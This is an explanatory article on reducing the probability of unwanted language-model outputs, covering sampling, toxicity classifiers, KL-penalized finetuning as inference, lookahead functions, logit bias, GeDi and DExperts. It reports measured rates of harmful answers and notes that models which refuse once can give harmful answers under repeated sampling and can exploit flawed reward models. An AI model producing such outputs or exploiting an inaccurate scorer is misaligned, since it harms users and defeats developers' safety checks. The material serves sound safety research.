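# Steering language models away from unwanted outputs: reweighting and finetuning

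## Unwanted outputs as a matter of probability

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes the probability of every possible next word. A simple procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training in how to answer. Training begins with predicting the next word in an enormous body of writing. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found a good deal of offensive and factually unreliable material in the web text used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A model trained on such text gives some probability to insults and falsehoods. Steering it away from unwanted outputs means lowering that probability, preferably without disturbing the rest of what the model writes.

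### How a language model writes

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over all possible words. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. In many schemes, a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. A small model may have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

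At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p(token v) = exp(logit of v) / Σ exp(logit of u), summed over all tokens u

Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating until the model emits an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

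Take the prompt "The referee was", and suppose that only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: "fair" with a logit of 2, "a" with 1 and "late" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Say the draw lands on "a". The model now computes a fresh set of logits, in which "total" gets a probability of 0.02, and after "total" it gives "idiot" 0.10. The probability of the three-token continuation "a total idiot" is the product, 0.245 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.00049, or about once in 2,000 attempts. The same holds at any length. With s₀ for the prompt and s₁ to s_T for the tokens that follow,

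p(s₁, …, s_T | s₀) = p(s₁ | s₀) × p(s₂ | s₀, s₁) × … × p(s_T | s₀, …, s_{T−1})

An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every token, and therefore every text, a positive probability. Training can make an insult extremely improbable, but only an extra rule on top of the model, such as setting the probability of certain tokens to zero, can make it impossible. Many systems also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 favours the likelier tokens, and in the limit of zero the program always takes the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, greedy decoding writes "fair" every time, so a tester who looked only at greedy output would never learn that the model could produce the insult.

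The total probability of unwanted output for a prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all the unwanted texts. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) calculated this sum exactly in a toy experiment with the small model DistilGPT2, one prompt ("This man is a") and outputs of at most two tokens. Even that took about 50,000 evaluations, roughly one for each possible first token. With 20 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts, so researchers have to estimate the total from samples.

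### Tests for unwanted text

To calculate the probability of an unwanted output, someone must first define a test for unwanted texts that a computer can apply to very many of them. In practice, an output is unwanted if it fails this test, and the probability of an unwanted output is the sum of p(s) over all texts s that fail.

The crudest test is a word list. Zhao and colleagues used a list of mostly swear words in their toy experiment. Checking a list takes little compute and gives predictable results, but it ignores context. If "idiot" is on the list, a sentence containing it fails even when the model is only quoting someone, while a vicious sentence in clean language passes. When Gehman and colleagues blocked GPT-2 from using a published list of slurs and profanities, a separate toxicity detector rated the output only slightly less toxic.

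That detector was the Perspective API, a commercial tool built to spot rude or disrespectful comments. It is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score new texts, and its score between 0 and 1 is meant to be the probability that a text is toxic. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5 as the threshold for calling a text toxic. Three of them also judged samples by hand, and they agreed with the classifier on 88 of 100 web documents but only 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2. The classifier makes some systematic errors, such as overrating the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority.

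A reward model, usually trained on people's preferences between answers, also scores texts, and choosing a threshold turns its scores into a test for bad outputs. In their larger experiments, Zhao and colleagues used two reward models. The first gave scores from about −7 to 7, and they counted anything below −5 as bad. The second gave scores from about −10 to 10, and they set the threshold at −7. They chose these thresholds after reading outputs, making them low enough that most texts below them were egregious. They acknowledge that this misses some bad outputs. A higher threshold would have included more texts that were only irrelevant or nonsensical.

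*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) takes the opposite approach to nonsense, counting it as a failure along with harmful advice. An automated judge sorts answers into categories, and every answer it does not label both safe and coherent counts as a failure. Failure rates from different papers may therefore not measure the same thing.

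Errors in the test for bad texts affect every method for steering a model, and they matter most when bad texts are rare. Suppose that one text in 10,000 is bad, and that a classifier catches all of these but also flags 1% of the harmless texts. Out of a million texts, it flags 100 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. The measured failure rate is then about a hundred times the true one, and a method that halves the measured rate may mostly have taught the model to avoid harmless phrases that trigger the classifier.

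### Distance and fluency

Lowering the probability of unwanted outputs is easy if nothing else matters, since a model that answers every prompt with an empty line never produces an insult. Researchers therefore also measure how much a method has changed the model and whether its output still reads like natural language.

For the amount of change the usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another:

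D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ), summed over all texts x

D(p‖q) is the average, over texts drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each text is under p than under q. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Write p0 for the base model, before any steering, and pθ for the model after finetuning, which is further training that changes its internal numbers. Suppose that p0 gives polite answers 90% of the time and rude ones 10%, that finetuning shifts this to 99% and 1%, and that the relative probabilities of answers within each group stay the same. With natural logarithms, D(pθ‖p0) = 0.99 × log(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.10), which is about 0.07, while D(p0‖pθ) is about 0.14. The order matters, sometimes drastically. If finetuning removed rude answers altogether, D(pθ‖p0) would be about 0.11, but D(p0‖pθ) would be infinite, because p0 still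 produces texts that pθ never does.

Zhao and colleagues follow the common practice of subtracting a multiple of D(pθ‖p0) from the reward during finetuning, so that the model stays fluent and varied and does not drift into odd texts that happen to score well. This penalty hardly discourages the removal of rare outputs. Deleting a text of probability one in a million from p0 and rescaling the rest gives a D(pθ‖p0) of about one millionth. The divergence is this small even if the change matters a great deal to the people who would have received that text.

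Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a reference model. For a text of n tokens, it is one over the nth root of the product of the probabilities that the model gives to those tokens. For "a total idiot", with the probabilities used above, that is one over the cube root of 0.00049, or about 12.7. On average, each token was as hard to guess as a random draw from about 13 equally likely tokens. Gehman and colleagues used perplexity to check that their detoxified versions of GPT-2 were still reasonable language models. The check is rough, since a text that repeats one phrase over and over can have a very low perplexity.

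### Small probabilities at scale

Even a failure that happens only once in a million answers will happen about a thousand times in a billion answers. The expected number of failures is the number of answers times the average probability of failure, whether or not the answers are independent.

The largest services produce more than a billion answers a day. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.627 billion messages a day to ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. At the 2025 volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,600 times a day. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), OpenAI has since passed a billion, so the daily message count is probably higher now.

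Many real failure rates are well above one in a million. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke content rules in actual use, per 100,000 answers: 110.2 times for sexual content, 63.4 for harassment, 39.0 for hate, 4.6 for extremism and 3.7 for self-harm. If the extremism rate held for all 2,627 million daily messages, there would be about 120,000 such answers a day. It may well not hold, since the figures come from a filtered part of the traffic, without business users or file attachments, and the labels come from an automated grader that the researchers say may be imperfect. But the daily count would be small only if the true rate were far lower than the reported one.

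For some harms the count matters less than whether the thing happens at all; one usable recipe for a chemical weapon may be one too many. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the chance of at least one failure in n queries, where query i has failure probability p_i and each gets one independently sampled answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

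If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unwanted output, the chance of at least one such output is about 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) equates this chance with the expected count, which is 1, but that approximation works only while the expected count is well below one. At three million queries, the expected count is 3 and the chance is 95%.

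The same calculation in reverse shows how little an ordinary safety test can rule out. Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. If 1,000 answers contain no failure, the true rate could still easily be 0.3%, which would mean nearly eight million failures a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume. Larger samples lower the detectable rate only in proportion to their size. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) estimates that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case if the rate is roughly 0.003%. OpenAI tests new models by having them answer real past conversations again, and its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of that method at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A rate just under that limit could still mean 13,000 failures a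 day at the same volume.

Angell and colleagues showed that checking a single answer per request can miss harmful outputs. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around refusals, to five safety-trained models and had an automated judge mark the answers. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B on greedy answers, but its share with 10,000 samples was lower, at 63.9%.

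These percentages depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having drawn a harmful answer, even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge is much more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, where its false alarms can hardly exceed two in 100,000. It is harder to tell whether the judge is as accurate on the other models' answers, but the broad finding, that refusing once is weak evidence of refusing always, does not depend on the exact figures.

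### Two places to intervene

A developer can lower these probabilities in two ways. Decoding-time control changes how the system picks tokens, or chooses among whole texts, during generation. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Finetuning changes those weights so that the model itself gives unwanted texts less probability. Many methods of both kinds approximate the base model's own distribution with the unwanted texts weighted down.

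## The distribution that both families aim at

To weight unwanted texts down, a developer must decide how much weight each text loses and where the lost probability goes. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, settle both questions with one formula. Take the base model's probability for each text, multiply it by a non-negative score, and rescale so that the total is one:

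σ(s) = p0(s) × φ(s) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(s) × φ(s), summed over all texts s

Here s is a whole text, φ is the potential, and σ is the target distribution. The normalizing constant Z is the average potential of the texts that the base model generates. Each prompt has its own σ and Z, though the formulas omit the prompt.

Only the ratios between potentials matter, since doubling φ for every text also doubles Z. If two texts have the same potential, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the base model. The probability removed from bad texts therefore goes to the remaining texts in proportion to their probabilities under the base model. This is why, in theory, the target keeps the base model's fluency and variety.

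### Three potentials

The simplest potential is a hard ban, with φ(s) = 1 for acceptable texts and φ(s) = 0 for bad ones. Z is then the probability that the base model writes something acceptable, and σ is the base model's distribution conditional on the text being acceptable. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. (Their printed formula has the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round, but the text around it makes the intention clear.)

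Of all the distributions that never produce a bad text, this one is the closest to the base model. Let q be any such distribution. Every text it produces has φ(s) = 1, so p0(s) = Z × σ(s) for those texts, and

D(q‖p0) = D(q‖σ) − log Z

The first term on the right is zero when q = σ and positive otherwise, so the smallest possible divergence is −log Z. For the model that was rude 10% of the time, this gives the same 0.11 as before.

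A classifier's probability that the text is acceptable can also serve as the potential. If the base model writes two texts equally often, and the classifier gives one a 95% chance of being acceptable and the other 5%, the first is 19 times as likely as the second under σ. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, then by Bayes' rule σ is the distribution of texts given that they are acceptable. Errors in the classifier distort σ. A vicious text rated 30% acceptable keeps 30% of its weight, and a harmless text about a minority rated 40% acceptable loses 60%.

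The third potential is φ(s) = exp(βr(s)), where r is a reward and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. One extra point of reward multiplies a text's weight by e^β. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the target, because Z cancels its effect. At β = 0 the target is the base model itself, and as β grows the target concentrates on the texts with the highest reward. If the reward is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for bad ones, the target approaches the hard ban as β grows, as Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. The classifier potential is the special case where β = 1 and r is the logarithm of the classifier's probability.

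In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) trace this exponential form to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975. They also note that it gives the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the base model, meaning that for each β, no other distribution earns a higher average reward at the same or a smaller KL divergence from that model.

A larger β also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates a meaningless text by three points, β = 1 multiplies that text's weight by about 20, and β = 3 multiplies it by about 8,100. Dai and Du treat the inverse of β, which they write as λ, as a limit on how far a model can exploit an inaccurate scorer. A developer can also multiply several potentials, such as a toxicity classifier's probability and an exponentiated helpfulness reward, to get a single target.

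### Why penalized reinforcement learning has the same target

In finetuning with reinforcement learning, a program draws texts from the current model, scores them with a reward model, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring texts become likelier. With the usual KL penalty, the quantity to maximize is

J(θ) = E[r(s)] − (1/β) × D(pθ‖p0)

where E is the average over texts s drawn from pθ. No target distribution appears in this expression, but a few lines of algebra produce one. First multiply by β and write the divergence out as an average of logarithms:

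βJ(θ) = E[ βr(s) + log p0(s) − log pθ(s) ]

Since βr(s) is the logarithm of exp(βr(s)), the three terms combine into one:

βJ(θ) = E[ log( p0(s) × exp(βr(s)) / pθ(s) ) ]

The numerator is the base probability times the potential φ = exp(βr), which equals Z × σ(s). Putting that in gives

βJ(θ) = log Z + E[ log( σ(s) / pθ(s) ) ] = log Z − D(pθ‖σ)

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on the weights θ. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as minimizing D(pθ‖σ). The best possible model is σ, which has a score of (1/β) × log Z.

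Suppose the base model writes bad texts half the time, the reward is −1 for a bad text and 0 for any other, and β = log 9, or about 2.2. Leaving the model as it is gives J = −0.5. Removing the bad texts altogether raises the average reward to 0 but adds a penalty of 0.315, so J = −0.315. The target divides the weight of bad texts by 9 relative to the others, which leaves them with a probability of 0.1. Its average reward is −0.1 and its penalty is about 0.168, so J = −0.268, the highest of the three. A developer who trains perfectly on this objective therefore gets a model that still writes bad texts 10% of the time, because removing the rest would increase the penalty by more than the reward.

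Korbak and colleagues read the formula for σ as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the distribution before seeing any evidence. The potential is the likelihood of the evidence, and σ is the posterior, the distribution after taking the evidence into account. This reading requires exp(r) to be a probability, so they assume that rewards are never positive. (Any reward with an upper limit can be shifted to meet this condition, since subtracting a constant leaves σ unchanged.) If a judge approved each text sampled from the base model with probability φ(s), the approved texts would follow σ exactly, and Z would be the overall approval rate. Training pθ to approximate a posterior is called variational inference, a standard technique in statistics. In its terms, βJ is a lower bound on log Z, which also follows from the last equation because a KL divergence is never negative.

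Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the objective includes a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the optimal model writes only the highest-scoring text. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, because the objective does not reward variety. They call this distribution collapse and cite signs of it in translation, summarization, story generation and several other tasks. They grant that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one, but they argue that a full distribution is still useful, for example as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

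Korbak and colleagues go on to suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for finetuning. They point out that reward maximization degenerates without the penalty, while methods that minimize a different divergence from the target, and are not reinforcement learning, work about as well as penalized reward maximization. That is fair evidence that the penalty matters a great deal. But the equivalence is an identity, so it cannot by itself favour one description of the same training over the other. The Bayesian language is also more literal for some potentials than for others. A calibrated classifier supplies a probability, but for a reward model the developer has to choose β to get an acceptable trade-off, because nothing in the evidence determines it. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little help in choosing such settings. They also admit that it does not explain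 why average reward in earlier experiments grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

More practically, this view separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. A model may misbehave because φ fails to capture what people wanted or because the method ended far from σ, and these faults need different fixes. Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, starts from this view and treats penalized reinforcement learning as one case of a broader family of methods that match a target distribution.

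The best model has a known formula, but the formula gives no practical way to draw samples, since an exact calculation involves a sum over all possible texts. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason to train. Finetuning fits an ordinary token-by-token model to σ once, in advance. Decoding-time methods leave the base model unchanged and approximate samples from σ afresh for each prompt. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use the equivalence to replace finetuning with decoding-time sampling. They steer agents built on models whose weights they cannot change toward the distribution that penalized reinforcement learning aims at. With enough computation during generation, their method outperformed GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs access to the weights.

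The equivalence does not hold for a hard ban. Because of the softmax, pθ always gives banned texts some probability, while σ gives them none, so D(pθ‖σ) is infinite for any weights. Penalized reinforcement learning can only approach a hard ban by increasing β. Using D(σ‖pθ) instead avoids the infinity and leads to different training algorithms ("Finetuning a model toward the target").

### Two meanings of β

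Authors use the letter β in two opposite ways, sometimes for the strength of the reward and sometimes for the strength of the penalty.

| Authors | Weight of the KL penalty | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 1/β | exp(βr) |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 1/β | exp(βr) |
| Wang and colleagues | 1, with the reward multiplied by β | exp(βr) |
| Korbak and colleagues | β | exp(r/β) |
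| Hwang and colleagues | β | exp(r/β) |
| Dai and Du | λ | exp(r/λ) |
| Blondel and colleagues | 1, with any scaling left to the reward | exp(r) |

Confusing the two is a large error. When β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a text's weight by about 1.1 if φ = exp(βr), but by about 22,000 if φ = exp(r/β).

### The exact next-token rule

The formula for σ applies to finished texts, but a language model writes one token at a time. To sample from σ this way, a program needs the probability under σ of each possible next token, given the text so far.

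Let x be a partial text. Its probability under σ is the sum of the probabilities of all the finished texts that begin with x:

σ(x) = Σ p0(x, c) × φ(x, c) / Z, summed over all continuations c

By the chain rule, p0(x, c) is p0(x) × p0(c | x). The factor p0(x) is the same in every term, so it comes out of the sum:

σ(x) = p0(x) × ψ(x) / Z, where ψ(x) = Σ p0(c | x) × φ(x, c)

The lookahead function ψ is the expected potential of the finished text if the base model writes the rest. With a hard ban, it is the probability that the base model finishes x without writing something bad.

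The probability of a next token v is the probability of the extended text divided by that of the text so far. Both contain p0(x) and Z, which cancel:

σ(v | x) = p0(v | x) × ψ(x, v) / ψ(x)

So the program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by ψ of the text extended with that token, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. Because of this rescaling, it does not need to compute ψ(x) separately. Equivalently, it adds log ψ(x, v) to the logit of each token v before applying softmax. Multiplying the rule over all the steps of a text gives back the original formula. From the second step on, the ψ in each denominator cancels the ψ in the previous step's numerator, which leaves φ of the finished text in the numerator and Z, the lookahead value of the empty text, in the denominator.

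The function also obeys a backward recursion. For a finished text ψ equals φ, and for any shorter one

ψ(x) = Σ p0(v | x) × ψ(x, v), summed over all next tokens v

A program could in principle compute ψ exactly by running the recursion from all the finished texts back to the first token, but there are far too many texts to do this except in toy problems. Practical methods learn an estimate of ψ instead ("Predicting how a partial text will end"). Zhao and colleagues (2024) call this estimate a twist function, and other authors call it a prefix scorer or value function.

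The last of these names comes from reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation is the total reward to expect from there on. With φ = exp(βr), define V(x) = (1/β) × log ψ(x). The recursion then becomes

V(x) = (1/β) × log Σ p0(v | x) × exp(βV(x, v))

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a soft Bellman equation and call V a soft value function. When β is close to zero, V is close to the average reward that the base model would earn from x onward. When β is very large, V approaches the highest reward still reachable from x. In between, V gives high-reward endings more weight than their probability under the base model. For example, if a partial text has two equally likely endings, one with a reward of 0 and one with −1, the average is −0.5 and the maximum is 0. With β = log 9, the soft value is −0.268. This equals the best score J in the earlier case, because the best score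 is (1/β) × log Z and Z is ψ of the empty text.

Blondel and colleagues derive the same recursion from the chain rule of probability, without assuming anything about rewards or optimal behaviour. They prove a one-to-one correspondence between ways of scoring whole texts and sets of next-token scores of this kind. A model that predicts only the next token can therefore represent σ exactly, including the looking ahead that σ requires, if its scores can be any function of the text so far. A real network is less flexible, and training may not find the right function, so the result does not guarantee that a finetuned model will match σ.

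### An example with two tokens

Suppose every text has two tokens. The base model starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, the text turns bad with probability 0.9, and after B, with probability 0.1. The first column of this table shows the model's full distribution, and the other columns show the results of four ways of steering it.

| Text | Base model | Hard ban on whole texts | Ban on the bad second token | Bad texts' weight divided by 9 | Bad token's weight divided by 9 |
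|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then bad | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| A, then acceptable | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| B, then bad | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B, then acceptable | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.494 |
| All bad texts | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.256 |

A hard ban on whole texts deletes the two bad rows and doubles the probabilities of the other two, so A now starts only 10% of texts and B starts 90%. The next-token rule gives the same result. The chance of finishing acceptably is ψ(A) = 0.1 after A and ψ(B) = 0.9 after B. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which rescale to 0.1 and 0.9. Both methods change the probabilities of the first token, before anything bad has appeared.

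A simpler system might let the model write as usual and forbid the bad token when it comes up. This also prevents all bad texts, but the first token has already been written by then, so A keeps its probability of 0.5. Half of all texts now consist of A followed by an acceptable ending, a combination that the base model writes only 5% of the time. If A is the opening of a stock insult, the model has to finish the phrase with a word it would hardly ever use there, and the result may be odd. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.69 for the hard ban on whole texts and 1.20 for the ban on the token. Banning tokens locally is therefore not the same as conditioning on an acceptable text, and in this case it distorts the model considerably more.

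The discrepancy comes from rescaling at every step. After A, the ban removes 0.9 of the probability and the program multiplies what is left by 10. After B, it multiplies by only 1.11. Rescaling therefore raises a text's probability most when its opening was most likely to go wrong. Dai and Du describe the same fault in methods that multiply the predictions of two models token by token, such as DExperts, which steers a base model using two others. They correct it by recording the total probability that remains at each step before rescaling and weighting each finished text by the product of these totals. In the example, the weights are 0.1 for the text starting with A and 0.9 for the one starting with B. Applying them to the two equal probabilities restores the correct 0.1 and 0.9.

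The last two columns replace the ban with a soft penalty. Dividing the weight of bad texts by 9 cuts their total probability from 0.5 to 0.1. The lookahead values are ψ(A) = 0.1 + 0.9/9 = 0.2 and ψ(B) = 0.9 + 0.1/9 = 0.911, so the probability of A falls from 0.5 to 0.18. If we apply the same penalty only to the bad token and then rescale, A again stays at 0.5, and the total probability of bad texts falls only to 0.256. This reduction is about 40% smaller than it should be, because nothing makes the model less likely to start with A.

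For a general base probability b of bad text, dividing the weight of bad texts by k reduces their probability to

b / (b + k × (1 − b))

When b is small, this is close to b/k, so a soft penalty reduces rare failures by a nearly fixed factor and never eliminates them. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, a one-in-a-million failure rate means 2,600 failures a day, and k = 9 would reduce them only to about 290. To cut the failure rate a thousandfold, β times the difference in reward between acceptable and bad texts has to be about log 1000, or 6.9. If the bad texts get only slightly lower rewards than the others, no reasonable β will achieve that, and raising β further mostly pushes the model toward whatever texts the reward model scores highest.

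### Methods that fit only loosely

Any steering method can be said to reach a target of this form, because one can define φ(s) as q(s)/p0(s) for whatever distribution q the method produces. The framework is informative only when φ is a score for texts that someone chose beforehand, and several common methods do not aim at any such score.

One of them is a fixed logit bias, a constant that a developer adds to the logit of a given token at every step. A bias of −log 9 on the bad token produces the last column of the table, and a bias of minus infinity produces the token ban. The exact rule instead adds log ψ(x, v) to each logit, an amount that depends on all the text so far. A constant bias on an insult is the same whether the insult is quoted or fresh, and it does not lower the probability of a harmless word that tends to lead to bad output. Rescaling at each step also adds the distortion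 described above.

Lowering the temperature has a similar defect. It raises the probabilities of individual tokens to a power, which is different from raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power to favour likely texts over unlikely ones. Dai and Du show the difference with a small example. One text starts with token A and has probability 0.4. Three texts start with token B, each with probability 0.2. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A is the more likely first token. Low-temperature sampling instead squares the probabilities of the first tokens, which gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.36, so B is more likely.

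Picking the highest-scoring of several complete samples comes closer to the exp(βr) target, because the score applies to the whole text. But Wang and colleagues note that with a limited number of samples, this method does not in general reproduce the target.

Plain gradient ascent on bad text departs furthest from the framework. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to raise log pθ(s) for texts in a dataset, while gradient ascent on the training loss lowers it for a collection of bad texts. Because the logarithm can fall without limit as the probability approaches zero, the procedure has no distribution to converge to, and a developer has to stop it by hand or add something to limit it. The procedure also doesn't specify where the lost probability goes. In the two-token example, lowering the probability of "A, then bad" might raise the probability of either acceptable text or of "B, then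 bad", depending on how the network's weights link the four texts.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) combine gradient ascent on bad samples with ordinary reward maximization, which counteracts some of this drift, but the combination still has no fixed σ. They draw the bad samples from a distribution built on the current model pθ. This distribution changes during training, so the search tracks the bad texts the model is still likely to write. In a few tests, building the distribution on the unchanging p0 worked less well.

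## Reweighting each token with a second model

The exact next-token rule adds log ψ(x, v) to the logit of each token v. Computing ψ takes too much compute, so many methods add a number that is easier to compute. This number may come from a fixed list, a second language model, a small change to the network's internal state, or the network's own intermediate layers.

### Fixed biases and banned tokens

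The simplest tool is the fixed logit bias. Adding a constant b to a token's logit multiplies its exponential by e^b and leaves the others alone. A token with probability p therefore ends up with probability

p × e^b / (1 − p + p × e^b)

which multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by e^b.

OpenAI accepts biases from −100 to 100 on some of its models. A bias of −100 multiplies a token's odds by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which OpenAI's *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*, a reference page for Java programmers, describes as a ban. Moderate values take trial and error. For a recipe site that should mention microwaves, OpenAI found that a bias of 1 often failed to produce the word and 10 produced it too often, so it chose 5. Biases of 1, 5 and 10 multiply the odds by about 2.7, 148 and 22,000.

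A bias applies to one token, but a word can often be written in several ways. In an example from *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, OpenAI's GPT-3 gives the token " Paris", with a leading space, a probability of 41%, and the token "par", presumably the start of "paris" in lower case, 13%. A bias of −1 on " Paris" lowers its probability to 20% and raises "par" to about 18%. Banning " Paris" completely raises "par" to 22%. A developer can also bias or ban "par", but that affects "party" and "parent" wherever the model builds them from the same token.

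Synonyms get past a ban in the same way, because rescaling spreads the banned token's probability over all the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. When OpenAI banned "pot" from a soup recipe, the model could write "saucepan" instead. That substitution is helpful in a recipe, but banning one insult makes all the other insults more likely. The replacement can also be strange. With "time" banned after "Once upon a", one model continued with "midnight dreary", from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Longer ban lists block more synonyms but also more harmless text.

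### GeDi: scoring every token by Bayes' rule

A bias that depends on the text so far can treat the same word differently in different contexts. In principle, an ordinary classifier could supply this bias. A program would append each candidate token to the text, run the classifier on the result, and favour the tokens with the best scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, writing one token would take 50,000 runs of the classifier.

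Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, reduced this to two runs. They used a class-conditional language model, which is trained on labelled texts with the label placed at the start. Given the label "good", it predicts the next token of a good text, and given "bad", that of a bad one. Each run yields probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once. Bayes' rule then turns the two sets of predictions into a classification of the text x extended by any token v:

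P(good | x, v) = P(good) × P(x, v | good) / [ P(good) × P(x, v | good) + P(bad) × P(x, v | bad) ]

The program multiplies the base model's probabilities by a power of this number and rescales:

p(v | x) ∝ p0(v | x) × P(good | x, v)^ω

Equivalently, it adds ω × log P(good | x, v) to each logit. An exponent ω above 1 strengthens the steering. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used ω = 30 for GeDi, which served as a baseline. At that setting, a token that lowers the probability of "good" from 0.9 to 0.8 becomes 34 times less likely relative to a token that leaves it at 0.9.

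Krause and colleagues made two further changes to the basic rule. They divided the log-probabilities of the text by its length before applying Bayes' rule, which made the method more robust for texts of different lengths. This also dilutes the effect of any single token, which may be one reason the exponent is so large. After reweighting, they deleted the tokens with the lowest probability of being good, but always kept enough tokens to retain a set share of the total probability. They also kept every token whose probability of being good was above a set threshold.

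Comparing two labels also helps separate sentiment from subject matter. A class-conditional model trained on film reviews tends to turn any prompt into a film review, but it favours words like "cinematic" under both the positive and the negative label. This preference cancels in Bayes' rule, leaving mostly the difference in sentiment. Krause and colleagues could therefore use a model trained on reviews to control the tone of book text, which that model could not write convincingly by itself.

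The class-conditional model can be much smaller than the one it steers. Krause and colleagues used a model with 345 million parameters (weights) to guide a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion, and generation time rose from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token. But the two models must split text into the same tokens, since the method combines their predictions token by token.

### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

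DExperts, the method of Liu and colleagues, skips the classification and works on the logits directly. It needs an expert, finetuned on desirable text, and an anti-expert, finetuned on undesirable text. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert for the same text so far, the program samples from

softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

where α sets the strength of the steering. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product and the difference into a ratio:

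p(v | x) ∝ p0(v | x) × ( P⁺(v | x) / P⁻(v | x) )^α

The factor is 1 when the expert and the anti-expert give a token the same probability, and below 1 when the anti-expert gives it a higher probability.

Suppose the text so far is "He is a total" and only three tokens are in play. With invented probabilities and α = 2, one step looks like this:

| Token | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert / anti-expert | Added to the logit | Result |
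|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | −2.20 | 0.023 |
| stranger | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.50 | +1.83 | 0.788 |
| mystery | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | +0.81 | 0.189 |

For "idiot", the weight before rescaling is 0.50 × 0.33² = 0.056. The other two weights are 1.875 and 0.45, so the total is 2.38 and "idiot" ends up with 2.3%. The step also makes "stranger" about 4.2 times as likely as "mystery", up from 1.5 times, although both words are harmless. Under the target σ, two texts with the same potential keep their relative probabilities, but DExperts preserves the balance between two harmless words only if the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the expert and the anti-expert.

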